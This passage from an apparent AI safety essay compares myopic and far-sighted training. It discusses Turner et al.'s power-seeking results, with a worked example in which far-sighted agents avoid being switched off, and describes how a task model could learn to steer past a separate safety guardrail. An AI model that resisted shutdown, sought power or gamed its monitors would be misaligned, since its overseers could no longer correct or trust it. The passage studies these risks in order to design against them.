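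When the goal is never to fail, the method makes the overseer responsible for foreseeing failures. If the overseer doesn't realize that a backup is the only copy, deleting it may well look like progress, and no later reward corrects the mistake. Training on real long-run outcomes could in principle catch dangers that no overseer had thought of. The choice depends on whether, in a given task, the overseer is more likely to overlook a danger or the agent is more likely to learn a scheme because it is rewarded later.

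Results on power-seeking give a second reason for caution about long horizons. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) measures a state's power by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. It proves that, under certain conditions, actions that keep more options open tend to be optimal and to bring more power.

Suppose an agent can take a final reward now, or travel for 100 steps to a junction and choose the best of ten final rewards there. All the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. With discount factor γ, the junction is the better choice with probability (10/11) × γ¹⁰⁰, which is 33% at γ = 0.99, 82% at γ = 0.999 and 91% without a discount. For most rewards, only a far-sighted agent goes to the junction. If being switched off is a state with no further options, a far-sighted agent likewise has more reason to avoid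 it than a short-sighted one.

However, a short horizon does not remove the tendency. Turner and colleagues' result that keeping options open brings more power holds for every discount factor from 0 to 1. Turner's later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that discounting changes the kind of power an agent seeks. Greedy policies might accumulate short-term power, and Blackwell-optimal ones long-term power. These results all concern optimal policies, and a trained language model is not one. It may also have learned from human writing to plan ahead, and a myopic training objective doesn't undo that.

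### A far-sighted check on a short-sighted agent

These arguments apply to the objective the agent pursues, and a system can look far ahead for safety without giving the agent a far-sighted task. The guardrail of Pandya and colleagues is already separate from the task model. The task model could learn from immediate approval alone, as in *MONA*, while the safety value covers as long a period as the designer can manage. The guardrail gets no reward when the task succeeds, so it has no incentive to set up a reward far in the future.

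How well separating the task model from the guardrail works depends on how the task model is trained. If its reward depends on getting past the guardrail, and its training covers many turns, the task model can learn to steer towards states that the guardrail wrongly accepts. There would be many such states if the guardrail let through 44% of the actions that its fallback cannot rescue. Training the task model without the guardrail, and adding the guardrail only in use, avoids this.

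A far-sighted safety value can also favour keeping options open. Pandya and colleagues give the example of an assistant that must keep a user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living. The policy with the best worst-case balance would never spend anything. Their guardrail limits this caution by leaving the agent alone until the value indicates danger, so the cautious policy acts only near the boundary of the safe set.

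What happens at that boundary depends on which states the designer counts as safe. If a stopped agent counts as a failure, the safety value rewards the guardrail for preventing a shutdown, and a longer horizon strengthens that incentive. If an agent counts as safe once it has stopped and handed its work to a person, stopping this way satisfies the guardrail. Software agents have an advantage over cars here, because many can stop at almost any moment without harm. But some operations, such as moving a database, are dangerous to leave half done, so the check has to come before the first step.
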